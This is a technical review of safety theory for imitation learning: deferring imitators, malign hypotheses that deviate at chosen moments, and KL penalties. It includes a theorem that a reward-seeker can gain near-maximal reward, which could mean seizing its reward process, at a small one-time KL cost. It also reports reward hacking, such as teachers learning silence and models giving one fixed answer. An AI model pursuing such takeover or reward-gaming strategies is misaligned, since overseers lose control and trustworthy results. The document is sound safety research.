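Cohen also noted that one question is enough to expose a single malign hypothesis when it deviates, even if it has a million times the true hypothesis's weight. The number of questions becomes large only if many separate hypotheses deviate at different moments. Christiano replied that a large advantage in length makes this possible. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding up to 100 arbitrary bits gives about 2^100 variants that are still no longer than the honest program. Those bits could be useless padding, or they could affect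 what the program does.

For most hypotheses, Cohen expected the number of questions to grow only as log(1/w). If the imitator first observes a paragraph written by the demonstrator, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one would probably have predicted a different paragraph. Each such observation halves the number of competing hypotheses, so a thousand of them could raise the true hypothesis from a weight of 2^(−1000) to a substantial one. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about pre-training, in which the demonstrator takes all the actions for a while before the imitator starts. Pre-training works well if many hypotheses disagree with the demonstrator early on, but it does little if one hypothesis errs at the first step, another at the second, and so on.

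Christiano agreed that the early period would probably go this way. But the conclusion then depends mostly on an informal argument and very little on the theorem, and Christiano thought someone should formalise that argument. Cohen agreed, but worried that the result might be little more than the same English sentence rewritten as an assumption. If malign hypotheses exist, the halving must also stop eventually, because a competent malign hypothesis makes no early errors. After that, Cohen expected the number of questions to be proportional to the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight.

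Cohen hoped that even this stage would go faster than Christiano's example suggests, because many malign hypotheses would deviate at the same moment. Some moments offer far more influence than others, and a single question at such a moment eliminates every hypothesis that deviates then. Staggered deviations would slow the imitator more, but a hypothesis that is eliminated early gains nothing from helping the others.

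Christiano doubted this. If an imitator asks at most a billion times and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses, then it must be at most 50% likely to ask at some of the two billion best moments to deviate. At least one hypothesis should be able to exploit such a moment. Cohen answered that the imitator has no fixed limit on questions. It asks whenever a hypothesis in its top set deviates, so the attempt fails unless the operators lose patience and raise α.

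Cohen's answer is correct for the algorithm as it stands. But it replaces a safety problem with a workload problem, because someone has to keep answering the questions. Nobody has shown that competent malign hypotheses would cluster.

### Learning from similar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no prior over programs. Their learner can ask a mentor for help, and it aims to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, who may make mistakes. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. They first prove that this assumption isn't enough in general, because in the worst case any learner whose rate of asking tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

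The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the learner choose in the others. If there are more regions than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough period the combined risk approaches certainty. As in Christiano's example, the danger comes from many possible exceptions with no common pattern.

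Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary learning methods can learn. The learner follows a standard learning method but asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. Both the total added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking for help then tend to zero.

The rate at which the learner asks questions can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Over a million steps, this is about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10. The learner also depends on a suitable measure of similarity. A legal threat may look much like an ordinary complaint, and if the measure rates them as similar, the learner won't ask a question.

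*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments that never reset and where actions have permanent effects. The learner's shortfall in reward and its number of questions still both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### If every plausible hypothesis is wrong

All the deferring imitator's guarantees require the true demonstrator to be on its list of hypotheses. If no hypothesis in the top set includes the worker's rule about legal threats, they may all agree on answering, in which case the imitator won't ask. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement, called realizability, often can't be met in practice. They suggest that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator may rarely cause them too, but they have not proved this.

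Instead of requiring a true hypothesis, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make the weaker assumption that at least s of k generative models are safe, without knowing which. Their method picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all k models give to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it gives no output. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe".

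With s = 1 and R = 1, this is exactly the rule of using the lowest probability and abstaining with the remaining probability. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the method will often give no output when they do. The deferring imitator has the same difficulty if its actions are words. If the top hypotheses about a writer disagree enough that it asks with probability 10% at each word, its chance of finishing a 100-word reply without asking is about 1 in 38,000.

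Kosoy noted that a malign hypothesis might also act through the physical side effects of the computation that runs it. No rule about outputs can block this, because it doesn't depend on which action the imitator chooses.

### Choosing α

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's starting weight. They can't say in general how to estimate that weight, and a designer can't calculate it directly because an imitator is only needed when the true hypothesis is unknown.

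If α is too high, the imitator can fail completely. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Koen Holtman imagined 10^10 hypotheses with equal weight. One is true, and the rest imitate the demonstrator until they can kill the demonstrator without consequences. With α = 10^(−4), only 10,000 hypotheses fit in the top set. The true one has a one in a million chance of being among them, so the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator without asking first. With α = 10^(−11), the top set contains every hypothesis, and including the true one prevents the attack.

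If α is too low, the imitator asks about almost everything. Bengio and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they used the same top set to block dangerous actions. In their simulation, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. A guardrail rejected an option if any hypothesis in the top set gave it too high a chance of exploding.

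Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few options and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected nearly everything, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. For intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary mixture, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the top set showed no clear practical advantage over the mixture in this experiment, despite its theoretical one. They add that finding the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

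### Waiting for the demonstrator

The theorems assume that the demonstrator is always there to answer. Holtman pointed out that after the killing in the thought experiment, every question would return an empty action. The imitator would gradually eliminate all the hypotheses that predicted anything else and settle into doing nothing, while still formally converging on its demonstrator.

The theory also assumes that the answer arrives within the same time step, so waiting does no harm. In practice, a car at 100 km/h travels more than 80 metres in the three seconds a passenger might take to look up and decide. Kosoy's rule likewise assumes that asking is never more dangerous than acting, which Kosoy said people should question. That assumption is reasonable at a help desk, where a customer can wait an hour, but not for a system that has to act before anyone can reply.

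Frequent interruptions are a burden in themselves. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2021 robotics method in which the imitator groups its questions. It starts asking when its estimated error exceeds one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. The imitator asks more questions overall but interrupts the demonstrator less often.

One of the main open problems Christiano listed for this approach is whether a system can safely wait for an answer. If many systems use similar hypotheses, the same unusual event could make them all stop and ask at the same time, just when people most need them to act.

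## What happens when a reward-seeking system is held close to the imitator

An imitator aims only to match its demonstrator. Developers who want more than that often take a language model that has learned to predict human text and train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward is a rough measure of what the developers want. It may come from another model that scores replies, for example, and that model will sometimes give a bad reply a high score. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, gives the usual formula:

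training score = expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ imitator).

The policy P is the behaviour of the system in training, Q is the imitator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty KL(P ‖ Q) is an average over actions drawn from P, so it is large if the policy often takes actions to which the imitator gives low probability. The policy with the best training score gives each action a probability proportional to the imitator's probability times e^(reward/λ).

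That multiplication can make a rare mistake common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a model that seldom produces bad outputs and an automated judge that wrongly scores them above good ones. Suppose the model produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries, and the judge scores it one point higher than a good one. The judge looks accurate on ordinary samples because almost all of them are good. With λ = 0.1, however, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,000. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 95.7%, and the trained model's KL divergence from the original is 6.4 nats.

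If the imitator would follow some course of action with probability p, a system that always follows it has a KL divergence of log2(1/p) bits from the imitator. The divergence is about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million course and infinite for one with probability zero. Limiting KL divergence is therefore an attractive safety measure, provided that the imitator assigns very low probabilities to things its demonstrator would never do.

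*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) described this penalty as universal among leading language models, but it no longer is. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, according to Lambert, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that describes the penalty as unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. Lambert also says that automatic checks of answers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary.

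### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

A designer who trusts the demonstrator wants to limit the policy's divergence from the demonstrator, but the penalty limits its divergence from the imitator. The theorem on total error doesn't guarantee that limiting one limits the other, because it bounds KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), an average over what the demonstrator does. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-line example.

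Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the policy both take it with probability 0.5%. Then

KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0,

KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats,

KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) = infinity.

Lowering the 0.5% makes the middle figure as small as we like, but the last one stays infinite. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For ordinary distance, that rule means two towns that are each within a kilometre of a third are at most two kilometres apart.

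A system that gains reward from an action has a reason to take it more often, even if the policy takes it only once in 200 steps. Taking it with certainty at a given step adds only ln 200 = 5.3 nats of KL divergence from the policy.

### Theorem 1: a limit on the cost of near-maximal reward

The main theorem of the paper, which Cohen and colleagues published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, shows how small this penalty can be after an unprecedented event. Trusted demonstrators take the first k actions, and a reward-seeking system then acts until step m. A utility function U scores the whole history between 0 and 1. The imitator, ξ, is the Bayes mixture over all programs, weighted by the simplicity prior. The reward-seeking system also uses ξ to predict how the world will respond.

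Let x be the history so far, V* the highest expected score that any policy could achieve from there, and v any target below V*. If an unprecedented event E has just happened, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(x)) + d bits.

The terms are as follows:

- KL(π ‖ ξ) is the total divergence over all the remaining steps, for whichever observations make it largest.
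- K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the score. "Add up the rewards" is very short.
- K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event.
- K(v × ξ(x)) is the description length of a number that tells a search when to stop. Here ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture gives to the history.
- d is the length of the remaining code, which includes a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. Cohen and colleagues describe it as small but give no figure. It doesn't depend on E, on the time or on m.

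The preprint divides the right-hand side by log 2. In base 2 this changes nothing, because log 2 is 1. With natural logarithms, the right-hand side should instead be multiplied by ln 2 to convert bits to nats, so the printed limit is still true but about twice as large as necessary.

The proof has five steps. Write Δ for the sum on the right-hand side.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above v. Nobody can compute the mixture exactly, but for any policy a computer can approximate ξ(x) times the expected score from below. The program contains v × ξ(x) as a fixed target and searches until its estimate for some policy passes it.
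2. For every hypothesis H, build the deviating hypothesis that switches to this policy when E happens. This adds at most Δ bits to H.
3. By the earlier argument about deviating hypotheses, these together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight when E happens.
4. After E, all the deviating hypotheses follow the same policy π. For any sequence of future actions a, therefore, ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π(a).
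5. It follows that log2(π(a)/ξ(a)) is at most Δ for every sequence, and an average of such numbers can't exceed Δ either.

The inequality in step 4 has the same form as the one behind the limit on total error, with a near-optimal policy in place of the demonstrator. The mixture can learn from any demonstrator with a short program because it gives every short program some weight. It therefore also gives some weight to a program for maximising reward, since that program is short.

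If Δ is 150 bits, the policy needs a total of 104 nats for the rest of its existence. Over a million steps, that averages about 0.0001 nats per step. A limit of 0.001 nats per step, which a designer might consider very strict, would allow nearly ten times the necessary total. Replacing the fixed limit with a penalty leaves the same weakness. With λ = 0.1, the 104 nats reduce the reward by 10.4 points, and a policy that gains 0.01 points per step makes up for this in 1,040 steps.

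The theorem guarantees only that such a policy exists within the limit. But a sufficiently capable system would choose the highest-scoring policy that the limit allows, so it would score at least as high.

### Why the policy pays only once

Only the first deviating action adds to the policy's divergence from the imitator, because the mixture treats the policy's actions as if the demonstrator had taken them. Suppose the odds are 1,024 to 1 against a deviating hypothesis, and that this hypothesis and the plain rule each assign zero probability to the other's actions. The first deviating action adds about 10 bits of divergence. The mixture then drops the plain rule and predicts every later deviating action with certainty, so those actions add none.

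This is the mistake from the game with two boxes, in which an imitator treated its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew. If the weights changed only in response to the demonstrator's actions, each deviating action would add a penalty of 10 bits, and a hundred of them would add 1,000. Long departures would then be heavily penalized, but the penalty for a single disastrous action would be no larger than before. With an ordinary language model as the imitator, the penalty can't repeat in this way, because the model continues whatever text it receives, no matter who wrote it.

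The policy can also delay deviating from the imitator until E happens. KL divergence adds up over time, so a policy that copies the imitator exactly until then has zero divergence and can still diverge by the full amount allowed.

### The amount of training data

The number of demonstrations, k, does not appear in the limit. Cohen and colleagues stress that more data helps only by using up simple events, so that the remaining events have a higher K(E). This increase is very slow; by the earlier estimate for powers of two, a thousand times more data adds less than one bit.

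The stopping number also depends on the history, because ξ(x) shrinks as the history grows, but the search needs only a rough value. If ξ(x) is around 2^(−1,000,000), the program needs about 29 bits for the exponent and 7 more to get within 1% of the target. An exponent a thousand times larger would add only about 10 bits. A designer therefore can't relax the limit much just because the imitator has seen more data, even if its predictions in familiar situations have become excellent.

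### When near-maximal reward is harmful

Cohen and colleagues argue separately that a near-optimal policy does harm; the theorem itself does not imply this. They imagine a system that acts in the real world and receives rewards through some physical process. It could guarantee maximal reward forever by taking over that process and preventing anyone from stopping it. They consider it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies like this could keep reward near its maximum permanently, and they assume the system is clever enough to find one.

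The theorem would be much less worrying if a safe policy could score almost as well, and it has little bearing on a system that searches poorly. But it does show that a moderately loose KL limit can't be relied on to restrain a system otherwise capable of such a strategy, even if no demonstrator would ever behave that way.

### Total variation distance does worse

Total variation distance is a poor alternative measure of closeness. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of possible futures. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if the imitator is perfect, the best-scoring policy under a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward.

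This is because moving probability from one future to another increases the distance from the imitator by the same amount, whichever future receives it. Suppose the policy had raised the probability of an action that wasn't optimal. Shifting a little of that extra probability to an optimal sequence of actions would raise its score without increasing the distance, so the policy wasn't the best one within the limit.

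With a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, a policy could take the most rewarding action 1% of the time even if the demonstrator never would. A KL limit rules this out because the divergence would be infinite, but only if the imitator gives the action a probability of exactly zero. The universal mixture gives every action at least a little probability, and raising an action's probability from one in a billion to 1% adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence.

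If rewards have no upper limit, small increases in a rare output's probability cause a different problem, because they add little KL divergence. If the one-in-a-billion output mistakenly scores 1,000 points, raising its probability to 1% gains the policy 10 points on average and adds only 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. It shows that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being more useful than the original model. This can happen with a perfect imitator. Theorem 1 describes a separate failure, because its scores lie between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous errors.

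### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of exploitation in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. A reward-seeking system writes a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a separate model, DistilBERT, scores how positive the reply sounds from 0 to 1, and that score is the teacher's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Mixtral also serves as the imitator, so they measure the teacher's KL divergence from it.

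An ordinary penalty on each token was hard to tune. Once the system found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the system from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the system a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and built a network that could not plan to exceed it. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use. The final budget was 10 nats in four training runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its system had learned to get much less reward than the others.

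The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and shorter exchanges leave room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used a large share at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence, after which staying silent required very little further divergence from the imitator. It also used part of the budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent too, but it used almost the whole budget on the same strategy, with moderate success.

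Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total divergence budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Silent replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

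They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
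| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

In every comparison, the teacher with more freedom to pursue reward usually came out worse and simpler.

The experiment gives direct evidence that a reward-seeker can find a simple behaviour that the imitator rarely produces and switch to it for a small one-time penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test the premise that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. Silence is probably optimal here, but it would have a short description whatever the reward was.

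The evidence is more indirect for the claim that imitators assign too much probability to actions their demonstrators would never take. With a budget of 10 nats, a system can always do something the imitator would do only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not count such conversations. Varied training text may well include blank or broken transcripts, which would make silence more typical of the data than of real teachers. The experiment also has no clear moment when something unprecedented happens, so it is weak evidence about novelty.

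### Evidence from later work

Several papers from 2026 are relevant to the explanation, but none repeats the experiment. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective reduces variety, whatever algorithm optimises it. This may partly explain why the teachers settled on a single behaviour. It doesn't explain why silence incurred such a small KL penalty, which depends on Mixtral's predictions.

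In another case, a system changes its behavior only where the change affects the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies language models that learn to solve problems without an answer key and are rewarded for answers that agree with the majority of their own attempts. A model can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer, right or wrong, and leaving its written reasoning almost unchanged. Since the answer takes up only a few tokens, the total penalty is small when each token is penalized for departing from the imitator.

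A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural, but the model can still reason in natural paragraphs to the conclusion that it should cheat. In a discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, another commenter suggests checking whether text looks normal when summarized as well as word by word. Nobody in that discussion had tested the idea.

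*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that, for models that learn from automatic checks, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the original model seldom cheats and the permitted divergence is small.

The penalty can still help. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that without it, systems that operate graphical interfaces lost variety in their behaviour early in training, and their scores on recorded steps predicted success in live tasks less well. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe, but it also lowered reward, so their final recipe omitted it.

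The path that training takes also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines runs that periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, doing this k times should give the same best policy as a single run with a penalty k times weaker. The two methods earned similar scores from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. Theorem 1 concerns the best policy within a limit, and real training may stop at a different policy.

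A system may stay close to its starting point even without the penalty. Shenfeld et al. (2026), in *RL's Razor*, find that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, even with no explicit penalty. They present this as a reason such models forget less of what they knew. This offers little reassurance about safety if, as Theorem 1 implies, some harmful policies also have a small divergence.

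### Measuring divergence from the deferring imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing what it refers to. In place of the Bayes mixture, they use the deferring imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its top set gives it. Write ν(a) for that probability and μ(a) for the demonstrator's. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, ν(a) can't exceed μ(a). Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

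KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Any policy within a given budget of the deferring imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take exceeds any finite budget. The guarantee holds at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true hypothesis's starting weight and α is the threshold for the top set.

In the earlier example of messages in French, the Bayes mixture gave forwarding a probability of 13.3%, so a policy that always forwards would have a divergence of 2.9 bits from the mixture. Using the lowest probability in the top set, 10%, raises the divergence to 3.3 bits. If the worker forwards 10% of these messages, the policy's divergence from the worker is also 3.3 bits.

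The budget still has to be small. With a budget of b bits, a policy can follow with certainty any course of action that the demonstrator would follow with probability 2^(−b). In their 2021 paper on the deferring imitator, Cohen and colleagues remark that people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%, and a budget of only 6.6 bits is enough to turn a 1% chance into a certainty.

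The remedy also increases the divergence when hypotheses disagree. In the French example, the lowest probabilities for the two actions add up to 0.7, so any policy that always acts has a divergence of at least log2(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits at that step, even if it copies the worker perfectly. If the hypotheses about a writer leave 10% of the probability unassigned at each word, the divergence over a 100-word reply is at least 15 bits. If no action has a positive probability under every hypothesis, every action makes the divergence infinite.

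The system must therefore be allowed not to act, and ideally it asks a person for help when it doesn't. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished histories a score of zero, so the system acts whenever its budget permits. It then has the deferring imitator's other drawbacks, including the potentially enormous number of questions and the need to choose α without knowing w.

Nobody can test the remedy on a language model yet, because there is no practical way to compute the deferring imitator for one. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction. But they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible hypothesis.

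They also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, though they expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance". One commenter on the paper objected that the plan works only until we want a system to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Another replied that if we can infer from past rewards what to reward in a new situation, we can probably infer from past behaviour what is normal there. The next reply was that we might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps were nothing a person would do. This seems the stronger point, because recognising a good result is often easier than imagining how to reach it.

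### Using the same doubt to make a system cautious

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL limit and uses the mixture's uncertainty about novel situations to make the system cautious. In the paper's theory, true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the system's hypotheses about the world allow rewards as low as −L, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can therefore bring little gain and, under these hypotheses, risks a very large loss.

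One or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other AI systems, can take control. A mentor does so at random, less often over time, so that the system can learn from what they do. A mentor also takes over whenever the system's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. Otherwise, the system maximises expected reward.

For any event E that has not yet happened, the mixture includes hypotheses in which E leads to a reward of −L forever. By the same construction as before, their combined weight is at least 2^(−K(E) − c), where c is a constant. Just after E happens, the expected reward is therefore at most

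1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−K(E) − c).

If L is large enough, the expected reward is below −1 and a mentor takes over. An action that would trigger E lowers the expected reward in the same way, so the system avoids it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the system never triggers E before a mentor has.

The expected number of times a mentor has to take over for safety is at most

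L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

where w is now the starting weight of the true hypothesis about the world, and γ is the factor by which the system discounts rewards for each step of delay. With L = 2^30, w = 2^(−1000) and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 7 × 10^13. Because this number is finite, the share of steps that need such a takeover tends to zero, but the guarantee is far too loose to plan around.

The system also can't be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never be the first to achieve something beyond its mentors' skill. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop the successor.

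## How far the theory applies to trained neural networks

The learners in these theorems weigh programs, but the imitators people build are neural networks. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the formula's outputs fit the data. For the theory to apply fully, networks would need a bias towards simple functions, training would need to act like Bayesian updating, and the bound on total error would need to hold with parameters in place of programs. That bound does hold for parameters, but only for a learner that nobody runs in practice.

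### The error bound for an average over networks

Bushnaq considers a learner that never settles on one network. It starts with equal weight on every setting of the parameters inside a large box, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average of all the networks. The description length of a particular network w* is then

C(w*, ε) = −log2 (share of the box whose networks match w* to within ε on every possible input).

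Two networks match to within ε if the log-probabilities they assign to each label never differ by more than ε bits. The tolerance is needed because parameters are real numbers, and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits.

For N inputs, any network w* in the box and any ε,

total KL divergence ≤ C(w*, ε) + N × ε + total KL divergence of w* from the demonstrator.

The proof repeats the dominance argument. The networks that match w* have a combined starting weight of 2^(−C), and each assigns the record at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. The average over the whole box is therefore at least 2^(−C − Nε) times the probability under w*.

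This learner favours simple functions even though it starts with equal weight on every parameter setting. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and a function needs 100 of them to lie within a particular 1,024th of their range, while the other 900 can take any value. The function fills a share of 2^(−1000) of the box, so C is 1,000 bits. If all 1,000 parameters had to be confined that tightly, C would be 10,000 bits. The 900 free parameters are like the "garbage bits" in a program.

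As with programs, the bound assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so C counts only networks that match w* on every possible input. A designer who knows that some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can exclude them and may get a smaller C.

Singular learning theory, an established theory of Bayesian learning in networks, uses a similar volume but requires a good match only on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq notes that the description length for all inputs should be at least as large, since a network that does well on all inputs also does well on familiar ones. The gap between the two lengths matters in a novel situation. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to match the help-desk worker on ordinary messages and 1,012 bits to match the worker on legal threats as well. Then only about one part in 4,096 of the parameter volume that fits the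 ordinary messages also handles threats correctly. The 12-bit exception gave the same odds for programs, and more ordinary messages won't change them. How large the gap tends to be in real networks is an open question.

The bound is also weaker than the one for programs because it sets no fixed limit on the total error, even if w* is perfect. In the example with 100 important parameters, halving the tolerance might take one more bit for each of them, or 100 bits in all. If C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001, the best choice of ε then limits the total error to about 1,424 bits after a million inputs and 2,420 bits after a billion. The average error per input still tends to zero.

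A commenter on *Proof idea*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch of this work, raises a related objection. In a continuous family of models, the total error grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, at a rate known in singular learning theory as the learning coefficient. A simplicity prior over such a family affects only a constant term, which may be small by comparison. The commenter concludes that program length is central to Solomonoff's theory because the theory uses a countable list of hypotheses. Computers store parameters with finite precision, which makes the list countable again, but the commenter expects a learner to behave as if the parameters were continuous until it has an enormous amount of data.

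### Two conjectures about networks and programs

A small C means that a function fills a large part of parameter space. It doesn't follow that a short program computes the function. Bushnaq offers two conjectures that would connect the two ideas:

1. A learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory predicts about as well as one that averages over networks. Its extra error is at most the length of a program that describes the network's architecture, plus small terms for precision.
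2. A learner that averages over networks predicts about as well as one that averages over such programs. Its extra error is at most the description length, in the network's parameters, of a machine that runs programs.

If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing the programming language. Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. He thinks the second is false in general. In the proof of the bound, a "neural network" is any family of functions with adjustable parameters, which would include polynomials, and an average over polynomials probably behaves nothing like an average over programs.

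The second conjecture might still hold for networks that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as recurrent networks, or transformers (the networks behind language models) that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq once thought this ability would be enough, but the proof was harder than expected. Idle parameters have to be harmless whatever their values, and attempts to ensure this kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. If the true factor were 2, the odds against a deviating hypothesis with 12 extra bits would be about 17 million to 1, compared with 4,096 to 1 under the simplicity prior. Adding a constant number of bits would be much less disruptive over a long run, though it could still change the outcome in a single novel case.

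*Proof idea* adds that in a network without recurrence, the learning coefficient probably relates more to the size of a circuit than to the length of a program. If so, arguments about whether the smallest circuit could contain an agent would be more relevant to such networks than arguments about the shortest program.

### Measuring the bias in small networks

Bushnaq's description length is a share of parameter space, which one can estimate by sampling if the network is small enough. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) did this for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Random parameters produced some functions far more often than others, and all the common ones were simple.

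That left open whether the bias was the reason trained networks predict well, since nobody could weaken it and observe the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to weaken it, using a ten-layer network of tanh units with the same seven inputs. When the network's random parameters come from a wider distribution, it enters a chaotic regime and its bias weakens.

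Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions with a binary output, or about 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and measured its complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for each width. They also trained the networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

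The networks whose initial parameters had a standard deviation of 1 predicted simple functions well. Those with a standard deviation of 8 did significantly worse, although both groups fitted the training data perfectly. Both did badly on very complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability, which gives them a description length of about 45 bits, against 128 for a learner with no bias. This bias still failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a prior proportional to 2^(−K) just cancels the growth and spreads its weight evenly over all levels of complexity. If the prior were proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together get 1,024 times the weight of functions of complexity 20. In the networks with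 narrow initial parameters, the prior came close to cancelling the growth exactly.

Similar effects appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small colour photographs, and error rose as they spread the initial parameters more widely or made the networks deeper. With the digits, the difference in error shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complex. These networks were too large for a full Bayesian calculation, so the explanation is based on the resemblance to the small case.

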